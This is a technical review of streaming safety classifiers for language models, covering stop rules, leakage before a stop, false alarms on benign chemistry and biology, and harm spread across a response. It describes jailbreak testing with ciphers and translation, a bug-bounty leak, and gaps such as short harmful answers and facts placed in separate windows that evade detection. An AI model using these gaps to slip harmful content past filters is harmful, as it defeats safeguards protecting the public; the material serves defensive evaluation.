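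The moving average behaves similarly. Cunningham and colleagues don't report their α. With α = 2/17, which gives the logits the same average age as in a 16-token window, the lone spike would raise the average only to about −2.6, and the steady change would trigger a stop at the 9th token.

Averaging logits over a window can miss very short harmful answers. Suppose a harmful answer is three tokens long and each token has a logit of +8. If the other 13 places in the window hold tokens from the request with logits of −4, the mean is −1.75 and the answer gets through, even though the probe scores all three tokens as almost certainly harmful. For this reason, Lenin and colleagues reject window averages and rules that need long runs. They add that ordinary test results don't reveal the weakness, because most test sets contain very few short harmful answers.

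This matters less for Cunningham and colleagues' purpose than for a general filter, because they are mainly guarding against long, detailed answers about weapons, which would fill a 16-token window many times over. It matters more when the whole reply is a single name or number.

Their experiments support smoothing but don't measure the delay it adds. They tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither smoothing nor the softmax-weighted loss. Either technique helped, and using both worked best. But they counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. This scoring reflects the false alarms that smoothing prevents but not the tokens it lets through before the average rises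 enough to trigger a flag.

### What gets out before the stop

To account for late stops, Sharma and colleagues cut blocked responses at the point of the stop and checked the text before it. That text was already harmful in 1.17% of their 10,000 attempts.

The 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those that the request check blocked before any answer appeared, which can't leak anything. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many stops came from the output classifier, so the share of its stops that came too late must be higher than 1.17%, by an unknown amount. The system missed about 330 attempts entirely, so late stops were roughly a third as common as misses, which is too many to ignore when comparing classifiers. The test covered only one threshold on unsmoothed scores, and a rule with a built-in delay could do worse.

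Qwen3Guard's developers compared the classifier's first flag with human judgements of where harm began. Annotators disagreed too much about the exact token, so they marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead. The first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of 813 responses. Results were worse on 569 samples that also included a model's reasoning before its final answer. Such reasoning tends to be long and loosely written, and the classifier caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases.

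Software around the classifier can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifiers, for example, score tokens in batches, so the user may see the rest of a batch after the harm has begun unless the application holds each batch until its scores arrive. A programming error can do more damage. The bug that let out up to 128 tokens (around a hundred words) after a flag appeared in a bug-bounty programme in which Sharma and colleagues offered invited participants rewards for beating a prototype. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers should attack the whole deployed system, not only the classifier.

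A short buffer can hide much of the delay. With a buffer of B tokens, the application shows each token only after the classifier has scored the next B. In the example where the 16-token mean stops the output at the 11th harmful token, an application without a buffer has already shown ten harmful tokens, even if it waits for each token's own score, while one with B = 10 has shown none. Lenin and colleagues recommend a buffer to anyone who can't tolerate leaks on the most severe subjects.

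A buffer delays the first word, but after that the text arrives at its usual pace. If the guarded model writes an assumed 50 tokens per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds for a buffer of 10 tokens and about 2.6 seconds for one of 128. A buffer also lets a developer choose a slower and more reliable stop rule, because the extra tokens the rule requires stay hidden until the decision is made.

A short buffer doesn't help if the classifier detects the harm only several paragraphs after it began, because by then most of the text is already on the user's screen.

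### What early judgement costs in accuracy

The Qwen team released streaming and full-response versions of Qwen3Guard in the same three sizes, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Lenin and colleagues averaged the published F1 scores over six English sets of responses:

| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Full response | 81.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

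The gaps of 2.5 to 3.1 points are slightly larger than the Qwen team's estimate of about two. One reason is that the Qwen team counted "controversial" responses as unsafe on some test sets and safe on others, reporting whichever setting gave each version the better score. An application can't choose its setting after seeing the answers. Lenin and colleagues count controversial responses as unsafe throughout. Their averages also leave out a seventh test set, of reasoning text, on which the 4-billion-parameter streaming version beat its counterpart 85.4 to 84.0.

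For that size, the largest gap (88.5 against 92.7) is on XSTest-Response, a set of answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. More than four in five of these answers are safe, so a rule that can't reverse a stop has many chances to cut off a safe answer. But the set has only 446 responses, and the gap can't all be attributed to judging early, because one version writes out its verdict in words while the other uses a small scoring layer trained on token labels.

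HaloGuard 2.0 appears to avoid the penalty. With only 0.8 billion parameters, it averages an F1 of 83.6 on the same six sets, level with the best full-response versions of Qwen3Guard. However, the vendor is reporting on its own product, and Lenin and colleagues chose the stop rule's two thresholds on the test sets. To see how much that helped, they picked the thresholds on one half of each set and scored the other half, which gave an average F1 of 83.3.

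That check covers the thresholds but not the training data. Lenin and colleagues built their corrective training set partly from the classifier's mistakes on these six test sets. They excluded the test responses and near-copies of them, but the new examples still target the kinds of error the classifier made on these tests, so the result could well be lower on unfamiliar material. The result is also uneven across the test sets. HaloGuard 2.0 does far better than its rivals on two of them and trails the best rival on the other four. On WildGuardTest, it misses 30.1% of the harmful responses.

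Streaming classifiers are meant to catch harm that begins partway through an answer, but choosing one by F1 can favor a version that is worse at this. The released classifier averages the weights of two models, one from each phase of training. In an earlier round of development, Lenin and colleagues compared such an average with the second model alone. The average had a higher F1 on the six test sets, at 81.0 against 76.3, but its recall on harm that starts mid-response was 47.6%, against 72.6% for the second model.

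The Streaming Content Monitor loses almost no performance by classifying responses before they are complete. Li and colleagues report a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of 97.9 for their 1.5-billion-parameter monitor, compared with 98.2 for a model of the same size that reads complete responses. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor scored 97.5 and the full-response model 92.8. The test may be easy, since ToxDectRoBERTa, an older and much smaller toxicity classifier, scored 96.9 on the complete responses.

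The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%. On average, it stopped them 18% of the way through. Nearly all the harmful responses in this dataset answer harmful requests, so some of these early stops may reflect the request rather than the answer. Harmful responses in the dataset average about 416 words, so stopping one of that length at 18% still lets a user read roughly 75 words, or four sentences. Whether those sentences were already harmful depends on where the harm began, which these percentages don't measure.

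## Telling dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry

Most of the words in a procedure for making a chemical weapon also appear in harmless texts. A history of the First World War, a hospital guideline on poisoning and the safety sheet for an industrial solvent all use words like "agent", "exposure" and "dose". Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a historian who asks about chemical attacks in that war and a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. They argue that harmful and harmless answers to such people share a subject and vocabulary but differ in how specific they are, how easily someone could act on them, and what purpose they point towards.

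The table compares five kinds of text on the first two of these differences.

| Text | Precise details | Help with making or using a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| History of chemical attacks | dates, places, casualties | none |
| Clinical answer about a poisoning | symptoms, doses, treatment | little |
| Safety sheet | exposure limits, storage, first aid | little |
| Encyclopedia entry on how a weapon was made | few | an outline nobody could follow |
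| Production procedure | many | a great deal |

Chemistry text is dangerous when it gives precise details that help someone make or use a harmful chemical, and a classifier has to recognise that combination however it is worded. It can't separate the rows by precision alone, because a safety sheet has more exact figures than most chemistry textbooks, or by subject alone, because the encyclopedia entry and the procedure are about the same thing.

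### Writing the line down

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for their chemical-weapons classifiers has a restricted half, which covers any conversation about acquiring, producing or formulating a Schedule 1 chemical, or about turning one into a weapon and delivering it. Schedule 1 is the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals with little or no peaceful use. The restricted half also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks, and for these it includes Schedule 2 chemicals, some of which have ordinary industrial uses. Because most entries combine a listed chemical with an activity, toxicity alone doesn't make an answer restricted.

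The list of permitted topics is much longer. It includes high-school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals, laboratory safety, and the chemistry of common medicines. It also includes "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", so chemical weapons are a permitted subject up to a certain level of detail.

Some of the permitted entries look odd until one sets them beside the restricted ones:

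| Restricted | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Purifying restricted chemicals | Purifying natural gas |
| Scaling up production of restricted chemicals | Scaling up agricultural production |
| Acquiring restricted chemicals | Ordering a product on Amazon |
| Developing release systems for a weapon | Developing release systems for a computer program |

Another permitted entry is "increasing concentration when working", which is about attention rather than concentrating a chemical. Sharma and colleagues probably chose these entries to stop the classifier from treating words such as "purify" and "release" as signs of danger.

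The permitted half of the constitution includes hacking into hospitals and building a gun from homemade parts, because "harmless" here only means "not about chemical weapons". The classifier should therefore give a low score to a plan for a bank robbery.

### From a list to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues turned these categories into training data using a helpful-only model, a language model trained to assist with anything and never refuse. The model wrote requests that spanned the categories, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each one. A second language model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers also added ordinary requests and answers from contractors.

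The next step, augmentation, makes altered copies of each example that keep its meaning and its label. Sharma and colleagues translated the examples into other languages, had a language model paraphrase them, and applied known jailbreaking techniques, alone and in combination. A harmful procedure and its French translation share few words but have the same label, so a classifier that has memorised English terms will do badly on the translation. In their experiments, classifiers trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks.

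Training data from the permitted categories helps a classifier catch attacks as well as spare harmless users. Sharma and colleagues trained with and without this data, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases, and found that including the permitted data improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because their thresholds have to respect a limit on false positives. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, so many attacks score below the threshold and are missed.

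Sharma and colleagues built one classifier from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and another from a model that had also learned to refuse harmful requests through general safety training. The classifier built from the base model was better. The researchers suspect that the safety-trained model had learned broad associations, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicted with the finer distinctions in the constitution.

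The training data are least reliable near the boundary between dangerous and ordinary chemistry. Earlier classifiers were also trained on automatically generated attacks and supposedly harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues dropped this material for the chemical-weapons classifiers because many of the supposedly harmless requests were so similar to restricted ones that they only added noise. The remaining labels are based on what the generating model set out to write, so they may be wrong when a model intends to write a vague overview but includes a detail that makes it usable.

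### One answer about pesticides

Lenin and colleagues mention a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a way of making something dangerous after several paragraphs. The table follows a schematic answer of this kind, with invented scores. One column gives the scores of a classifier that reacts to vocabulary, and the other gives those of a classifier that has learned to score the usable detail in the text so far. Each score is taken at the end of the passage, and the application stops the output at 0.90.

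| Passage | Reacts to vocabulary | Reacts to usable detail | What changes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some pesticides can poison people as well as insects." | 0.35 | 0.01 | General toxicology |
| "They disrupt the nervous system, and hospitals treat the poisoning with antidotes." | 0.50 | 0.01 | Medical facts, still general |
| "Research on insecticides in the 1930s led to the first nerve agents." | 0.93 | 0.03 | An alarming term in a historical statement |
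| "Making such an agent takes several stages and trained chemists." | 0.94 | 0.10 | Production comes up, with nothing to act on |
| "The first stage is to" | 0.94 | 0.25 | The sentence could lead to an outline or an instruction |
| [restricted procedure] | 0.95 | 0.98 | Instructions detailed enough to follow |
| "Always wear gloves." | 0.95 | 0.98 | Harmless advice after a procedure |

The score should rise most at the sixth passage, where the answer goes from describing production to giving directions a reader could follow. The small rise just before it reflects uncertainty, and a classifier that forecasts future harm would give a higher score there. The score stays high for the advice about gloves because the prefix now contains the procedure.

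The right-hand score is meant to stay almost the same if an editor replaces "nerve agents" with "weapons" in the third passage. The score for the restricted procedure should stay near 0.98 if the editor rewrites it in blander words but leaves every instruction usable. The fifth passage's score should drop back towards 0.10 if the passage continues with the name of a historical research programme.

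The classifier that reacts to vocabulary stops this answer at the third passage, three passages before any harm. A test that only counts verdicts on whole responses would score this as a success, since the response is harmful and the classifier flagged it. But the same classifier would cut off a lecture on the history of insecticides at the same sentence. A test set needs both the harmful answer and the lecture to distinguish this classifier from one that detects harm.

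### The chemical-weapons test of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers with ten questions about chemical weapons, which they disguised in thousands of ways. They combined published jailbreaks, attacks their own testers had found, and alterations such as ciphers and translation. They kept only the attempts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse. The main results come from 5,681 attempts whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' augmented training data.

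They ran the attempts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with and without classifiers they had built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 14% | 95% |
| Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra compute | | 23.7% |

Anthropic reports that 4.4% of attempts succeeded with classifiers, or about 250 of the 5,681. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. The difference of 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations.

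The test covers disguises better than chemistry, because all 5,681 attempts are variations on ten questions. A high score shows that the classifiers recognise those questions, or their answers, in many disguises. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle the hundreds of other questions that might come up in a weapons programme.

Grading the attempts also requires telling dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry, as the classifiers must. An attempt counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics found in unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones, and a language model confirmed that the answer addressed the original question. Sharma and colleagues warn that grading by counting expected items of dangerous detail sometimes fails to separate general information from specific, usable content. Some of the 250 successes may therefore have been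 harmless overviews, and a short answer with one crucial detail could have counted as a failure.

### How often harmless chemistry sets off a classifier

The 19 extra refusals come from ordinary traffic, very little of which is about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from the WildChat collection. The guarded model refused 3.6% of the requests, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. That is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points in general traffic, although the two samples come from different services. Some of these blocks may have been correct, because the language model that selected the conversations for being about chemistry did not check whether they were harmless.

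Exam questions are a cleaner test because there is no doubt about why they are asked. The classifiers had a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which experts wrote to be hard even for graduate students.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced chemistry. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams when each was set to catch 20% of attacks. But the complete system caught 95%, and size may help less when a classifier has to catch nearly every attack. Graduate-level questions may also set off false alarms because they contain the kind of technical detail that marks a dangerous answer. The classifier would then be reacting to precision alone, which is only half of the combination.

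These figures describe classifiers that guarded a 2024 model. Cunningham and colleagues built a successor that flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in production, but that figure also covers all traffic, so the rate for chemistry could be much higher. If chemistry made up 1% of exchanges and accounted for every flag, the successor would have flagged 5% of chemistry exchanges.

More recent reports give only partial information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model refuses benign requests at one of the lowest rates among recent models, but that rate covers benign requests in general, not just those about chemistry. The model has real-time classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and a procedure for exempting approved users from these classifiers.

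The clearest recent evidence concerns biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic says the classifiers deliberately block some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin.

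In June 2026, an anonymous tester put 120 MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 (*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*). The model's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology and 9 on college chemistry, including one on infrared spectroscopy. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. An older Claude model answered all 120.

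With only 15 chemistry questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The tester also told the model to reply with a single letter, which can't contain a dangerous procedure. The blocks must therefore have depended on the questions, so they are evidence of how broad the safeguards are, not of how well a classifier reads an answer token by token.

In August, Anthropic announced an updated classifier, retrained on new data generated from a constitution that it had rewritten to describe benign uses in more detail. In the company's own tests, the update cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. At that rate, a classifier that had diverted 60 of every 100 harmless questions would still divert nine. Sharma and colleagues had earlier reduced false positives in a similar way, adding permitted categories wherever an earlier classifier was too strict.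 Describing permitted uses better can evidently prevent many false positives on ordinary science. Anthropic still diverts requests in toxicology, virology and molecular design.

### Two kinds of false alarm and a failed repair

Lenin and colleagues group false positives by what triggers them. A topical false positive, which they call a boundary false positive, stops a legitimate answer because its subject is close to a restricted one, as when a classifier flags a defensive explanation of a software vulnerability. A lexical false positive stops an ordinary answer because one word has a second meaning, such as "coke" for the drink or "shoot" in advice about photography. Another kind is triggered by the request, before the answer has any content.

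Lexical errors are comparatively easy to correct with examples of the innocent meaning. To address topical errors, Lenin and colleagues' first training set included 180,301 responses to requests near the edge of a restricted category, more than a third of the total. Many of these responses discuss a dangerous subject in a historical, clinical or defensive way, at different levels of detail. They were meant to teach the classifier where the line between safe and unsafe falls within that range, rather than that the whole subject is unsafe.

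The classifier still raised too many false alarms. To reduce them, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe and retrained it. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points. They concluded that the classifier had begun to treat entire subjects as safe.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier can recognise the subject of an answer but not how usable its details are, and that its training data contain 100 answers on one subject, 60 unsafe and 40 safe. It minimises its loss by scoring all of them 0.6. If the developers relabel 30 borderline unsafe answers as safe, the best score drops to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier goes from flagging every answer on the subject to flagging none. It loses its correct alarms along with the false ones, and is no better at telling unsafe answers from safe ones. HaloGuard 2.0 could already distinguish some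 unsafe answers from safe ones on the same subject, which would explain why its recall fell by only 17 points.

The fix that worked was to pair every safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers respond to the same request in similar words and at similar length, but only one gives real help with causing harm. A classifier that goes by subject alone can do no better than predict 0.5 for both. To lower its loss further, it has to use the differences between them.

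This also suggests why examples close to the line helped Lenin and colleagues, although Sharma and colleagues had found similar material too noisy to use. Such examples are very informative when labeled correctly but harm training when mislabeled, and Lenin and colleagues had an independent judge check both labels in every pair.

On the six English test sets, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912 between the first classifier and the released one, while recall rose from 69.8% to 80.5%. The improvement can't be attributed to the twins alone, because Lenin and colleagues also changed the stop rule and averaged the weights of two models. On one of the test sets, Aegis 2.0, the false positive rate fell only from 27.7% to 27.0%.

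Some of the remaining apparent errors are not clearly errors. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of their classifier disagreed with the test sets. They judged 66.6% to be real mistakes by the classifier. They thought the test set had the wrong label in 19.4%, and its policy differed from their own constitution in 18.1% (a few cases fit two categories). A developer reviewing its own product has a reason to find fault with the test. Even so, the disagreements over labels and policy concern finished texts that everyone could read in full, and more training would not settle them.

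### The same text in different hands

The last difference that Lenin and colleagues name is purpose, which often isn't evident from the text. If a user writes that nobody must notice the poisoning, a classifier that reads the request can use that statement. A plain question about overdose thresholds contains no such evidence, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask it in the same words and get the same correct answer.

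Legitimate research often overlaps with dangerous work. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic adds that capable attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

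A classifier always gives the same input the same score, so a single threshold either blocks the text for both people or allows it for both. A bigger network or cleaner labels would not change that.

What the developer can decide is which mistake costs more. Suppose that a share p of the people who would receive a certain answer are hostile. Let H be the extra harm that the answer makes possible in hostile hands, and B its benefit to each legitimate user. Stopping the answer is worthwhile if

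p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one person in 1,000 is hostile, blocking is justified only when H is more than 999 times B. Information about a common medicine will seldom meet that condition, because it is useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere. Practical help with making a weapon that could kill thousands may well meet it, even though nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. Anthropic makes essentially this case for accepting so many false positives in biology. But nobody can measure p or H with any confidence, and a developer who assumes a large enough H can justify blocking almost anything.

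The remaining way to tell the nurse from the poisoner is to find out who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Two people can then send the same question and get different answers, because the system has information about them that isn't in the text.

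## Harm assembled across a whole response

In the pesticide example that Lenin and colleagues mention, the dangerous procedure appears in one stretch of text, which a classifier could recognise without seeing the rest of the response. If the same details were spread over ten paragraphs of otherwise ordinary science, one in each, no single paragraph would contain the procedure, but a reader who collected the details would still have it.

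Write h(s) = 1 if a piece of text s is harmful and h(s) = 0 if it is harmless. A response made up of sentences s₁ to sₙ contains assembled harm if

h(s₁) = h(s₂) = … = h(sₙ) = 0, but h(s₁ s₂ … sₙ) = 1

Hardly any word is harmful on its own, so almost every dangerous text is harmless token by token. Assembled harm is therefore defined at the level of sentences. It is the harder case, in which whole sentences or paragraphs also look harmless one at a time.

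### A door code in four paragraphs

The problem is easier to examine in an example without chemistry. Suppose a chatbot for an office building must not reveal the four-digit code to a storeroom. In a long answer about the building, it mentions one digit of the code in each of four paragraphs. Each digit divides the number of possible codes by ten, so it gives log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information.

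| Digits given | Codes left | Information still missing | Time to try every code, at 5 seconds each | Chance of opening the door in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 13.9 hours | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 83 minutes | 0.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 8 minutes | 3% |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 50 seconds | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits | 5 seconds | 100% |

The response contains the full code only at the fourth digit, which makes that digit the obvious place for the onset, although a thief with the first three can find the last in less than a minute. All four digits carry the same information in bits, but which one is most useful to the thief depends on the lock. If the lock allows unlimited tries, it is the first digit, which saves more than 12 hours. The fourth is the most useful when the lock shuts down after three wrong tries, because it raises the chance of success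 from 30% to 100%.

The text doesn't determine which of these measures is right. Anyone who labels an onset here has to decide how much help is too much, and a sensible decision depends on the lock.

No particular digit is the harmful one either. If the chatbot mentions the digits in another order, a different digit completes the code. Deleting any one of the four paragraphs leaves the thief with ten codes to try.

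The harm also depends on what the reader already knows. A thief who has three of the digits needs only one harmless-looking sentence, and a classifier cannot detect what the thief already has. Chemistry is harder to assess because some details are in every textbook and others are hard to find, whereas every digit of a code carries the same number of bits.

### Maximum, sum and whole-prefix scores

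The simplest case of assembled harm involves two facts, A and B, that are dangerous only together. Suppose a classifier scores each fact in isolation, and the application flags a response if its highest score reaches a threshold. To flag a response containing both facts, at least one fact must reach the threshold on its own. But then the application also flags a response containing only that fact, so no choice of scores and threshold can flag only the pair.

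Adding the scores works better. If a and b are both 0.6 and the threshold is 1, a response that states either fact once passes, while a response that states both scores 1.2 and is flagged. But a response that states A twice also scores 1.2 and is wrongly flagged. Changing the scores doesn't fix this. If a + b is at least 1, the larger score is at least 0.5, so stating the fact with that score twice reaches the threshold.

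A developer could count each distinct fact only once, but that fails as soon as there are more facts. Suppose the building has two doors with two-digit codes. A and B are the digits for the laboratory, and C and D are the digits for the office. A with B opens a door and so does C with D, while A with C and B with D open nothing. To flag both dangerous pairs, the scores must satisfy

a + b ≥ 1 and c + d ≥ 1

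Adding the two conditions gives (a + c) + (b + d) ≥ 2, so at least one of the harmless pairs also reaches 1. A sum measures how much sensitive material a response contains, but not whether the pieces fit together.

A score computed from the whole prefix doesn't have this limitation, because it can in principle be any function of the request and the text so far. It can stay low after A, even if A is repeated, and rise at the token that completes B. The table compares the three methods. Its whole-prefix scores are invented.

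| Response | Highest isolated score | Sum of isolated scores | Whole-prefix score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| A, then A again | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| A, then B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.95 |

Many streaming classifiers also use a stop rule that takes the highest score or counts high scores, but unlike in the two methods that just failed, each score already reflects everything earlier in the response, so a single high score at the end of B is enough. Assembled harm is also compatible with the rule that Li and colleagues built into their training loss, that a harmful response must contain at least one high-scoring word, because that word can be the one that completes the combination.

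A classifier that scores every token can therefore detect assembled harm in principle, but even a perfect score can come too late. If the application stops the door-code answer just before the fourth digit, the thief already has three digits and only ten codes to try. To leave the thief with 1,000 codes, the application would have to stop before the second digit, when the response contains much less evidence of harm.

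### What the training data leave out

Onset labels work poorly for assembled harm. For Lenin and colleagues' first training set, a language model quoted the earliest unsafe passage, but every sentence in the door-code answer is harmless on its own. One judge might quote the third digit and another the fourth, or one might call the whole response safe. Because the loss excludes responses on which two judges disagree, the classifier may never be trained on some of the clearest cases of assembled harm.

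The Qwen team's labelling method is better suited to the problem, because its judge reads the entire prefix and can mark the onset where the combined content becomes unsafe. Sharma and colleagues use final labels, which don't require locating an onset. Both methods still need training responses in which the harm is spread out, and a judge that notices it.

Harm assembled across a whole response seems to be rare. In HaloGuard 2.0's first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues explain that models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering it immediately. A classifier can learn to flag these responses without connecting a late sentence with an early one.

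About half of the unsafe responses in the second training set begin harmlessly, but the harm still comes in one block. These examples train a classifier to recognise harm that starts late, which is different from recognising harm that no single block contains.

FineHarm, the word-labelled dataset, has a similar bias, because most of the harmful responses that Li and colleagues kept have many harmful sentences. The 12,677 responses in the main harmful group average about 21 sentences, of which roughly ten (46%) are labelled harmful. Suppose a classifier scores each sentence in isolation and detects half of the harmful ones. If its misses are independent, it misses all ten in about one response in 1,000. It would flag almost every response in this group without combining information across sentences, so training on the group does little to teach it to combine them.

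A developer could construct the missing examples. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text. In its pipeline, a language model writes a question that is innocent by itself but harmful when asked about a particular image. Separate checks confirm that the question's wording is harmless on its own and that answering it about the image would enable harmful activity. The pipeline also pairs each image with a harmless question, so that a model trained on the data learns to refuse the harmful combination rather than every question about the image.

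The same method could be applied to two facts in a response. Training data would include A with B and C with D, labelled unsafe, and A with C and B with D, labelled safe. Adding up a separate score for each fact cannot label all four pairs correctly, so a classifier could get them all right only by learning which facts belong together.

### Two facts in different windows

A classifier can connect two facts only if it still has information about the first when it reaches the second. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, including its instructions, the user's request and the response. For longer responses, Lenin and colleagues score two windows, one at the start and one at the end, and use the higher score wherever the two overlap. They did this because an earlier model could miss a harmful passage that followed a long stretch of harmless text.

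Two windows can catch a harmful passage at either end of a response, but not harm that comes from combining two facts that are far apart. Suppose the instructions and the request take up 512 tokens of each window, leaving 1,536 for the response. In a response of 2,500 tokens, one window covers tokens 1 to 1,536 and the other tokens 965 to 2,500. If fact A is at token 300 and fact B is at token 2,300, neither window contains both. Taking the higher of the two window scores then fails for the same reason as taking the higher of two isolated scores. In a response of 4,000 tokens, neither window would cover tokens 1,537 to 2,464.

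When a response is streamed, nobody knows where it will end until the guarded model finishes writing it. The second window therefore has to either move with the text, which means recomputing scores, or wait until the response is complete, by which time the user may have read it.

Window sizes vary. Li and colleagues limited their monitor to 4,096 tokens. In their experiments on classifier size, Sharma and colleagues excluded only training examples longer than 100,000 tokens. The average Claude.ai response in their sample, about 607 tokens, would fit into any of these windows, so the limits matter mainly for long technical answers. A large window lets a classifier connect distant facts, but the classifier still has to learn to do so.

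### Evidence that grows slowly

A classifier with a large window and good training data can still let a dangerous response through if the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose one response in 1,000 on some subject is harmful, and each new technical detail is four times as likely to appear in a harmful response as in a harmless one, independently of the other details. After k details, the odds that the response is harmful are 4ᵏ to 999.

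| Details so far | Probability that the response is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 94% |

With a threshold of 0.90, the application stops the response at the seventh detail. A response with only six details gets through, even if those six are enough to be dangerous. The classifier's score is still accurate, because one in five responses with six such details is harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would stop the response at the fifth detail, but about half of the responses stopped there would be harmless.

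The example also separates the probability that a response is harmful from the amount of usable information it contains, which a single score tends to mix up. Either can rise steeply while the other rises steadily. A classifier may treat three digits of a door code mentioned in passing as street numbers, and so assign a low probability of harm to a text that leaves only ten codes to try.

### Tests that come close

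There is little direct evidence about harm assembled within one response, and the nearest tests use somewhat different material. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. Each task breaks a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate individually. They gave the task descriptions to four downloadable guards, first with only the opening step and then with more and more steps added. The guards flagged fewer than 5% of the opening steps and between 15% and 27% of the complete sequences.

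Joining the steps helped, which is consistent with the guards being able to combine information to some extent. But they still missed roughly three quarters or more of the harmful tasks when given every step. The tasks concern computer misuse, and the guards were reading instructions to an agent, not a chatbot's answer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how guards would perform on chemistry.

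Replies can also be harmful without any openly toxic phrase, for example when they give bad medical advice in a supportive tone. *AERIC* (2026) compares several guards on two datasets of this kind using AUROC, the chance that a guard gives a randomly chosen unsafe reply a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.68 on DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 dialogue examples, and 0.82 on a set of 550 advice examples.

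WildGuard, which classifies complete responses, scored 0.69 on DiaSafety and 0.68 on the advice, so seeing the whole reply did not guarantee success. The two guards differ in size and training, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is in recognising this sort of harm rather than in having to judge early. DiaSafety also doesn't test whether a guard can detect facts that add up to harm within a single reply, because the harm in it usually depends on the surrounding conversation.

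### Measuring harm as accumulated detail

Sharma and colleagues graded complete answers with a rubric, which rates an answer's harmfulness by counting how many of the expected dangerous details it contains. This method suits assembled harm much better than an onset label does.

They built a separate rubric for each test question. A helpful-only model answered the question five times. A language model listed the key information in each answer, sorted by topic, and then merged the five lists into one. They instructed it to leave out general knowledge, most safety advice and anything already in the question. A typical answer contained 8 to 18 topics.

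Another language model then gives an answer one point for each topic on which it includes at least one expected item. More items on the same topic don't add points, so repetition doesn't raise the score. If an answer is in code, a language model first rewrites it in plain English.

To count as having half the detail, an answer in the human test had to cover at least α/2 topics, rounded up, where α is the average number of topics that unguarded answers covered. Unguarded answers covered about two thirds of the merged rubric, so for a rubric with 12 topics, α would be about 8 and the pass mark would be 4, only a third of the rubric.

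A rubric score rises point by point through a response, much as the number of known digits rises in the door-code answer, so nobody has to say where the harm begins. Someone does have to set a pass mark, which is again a choice about degree. Unlike a streaming classifier, the grader has the forbidden question the attacker wanted answered, a list of what a full answer contains, and the finished text.

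In principle, a developer could count rubric topics after every token and train a classifier to predict the count. This would require a rubric for every dangerous question that might come up, whereas the human test needed only ten.

The main weakness of a rubric is that every topic is worth one point. Suppose a rubric for the door code has eight topics: each of the four digits, the door's location, the make of the lock, the type of keypad and how to reset it. An answer with only the digits is enough to open the door, but it scores 4 out of 8, the same as an answer that covers only the other four topics and leaves all 10,000 codes possible.

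### The human test of 2025

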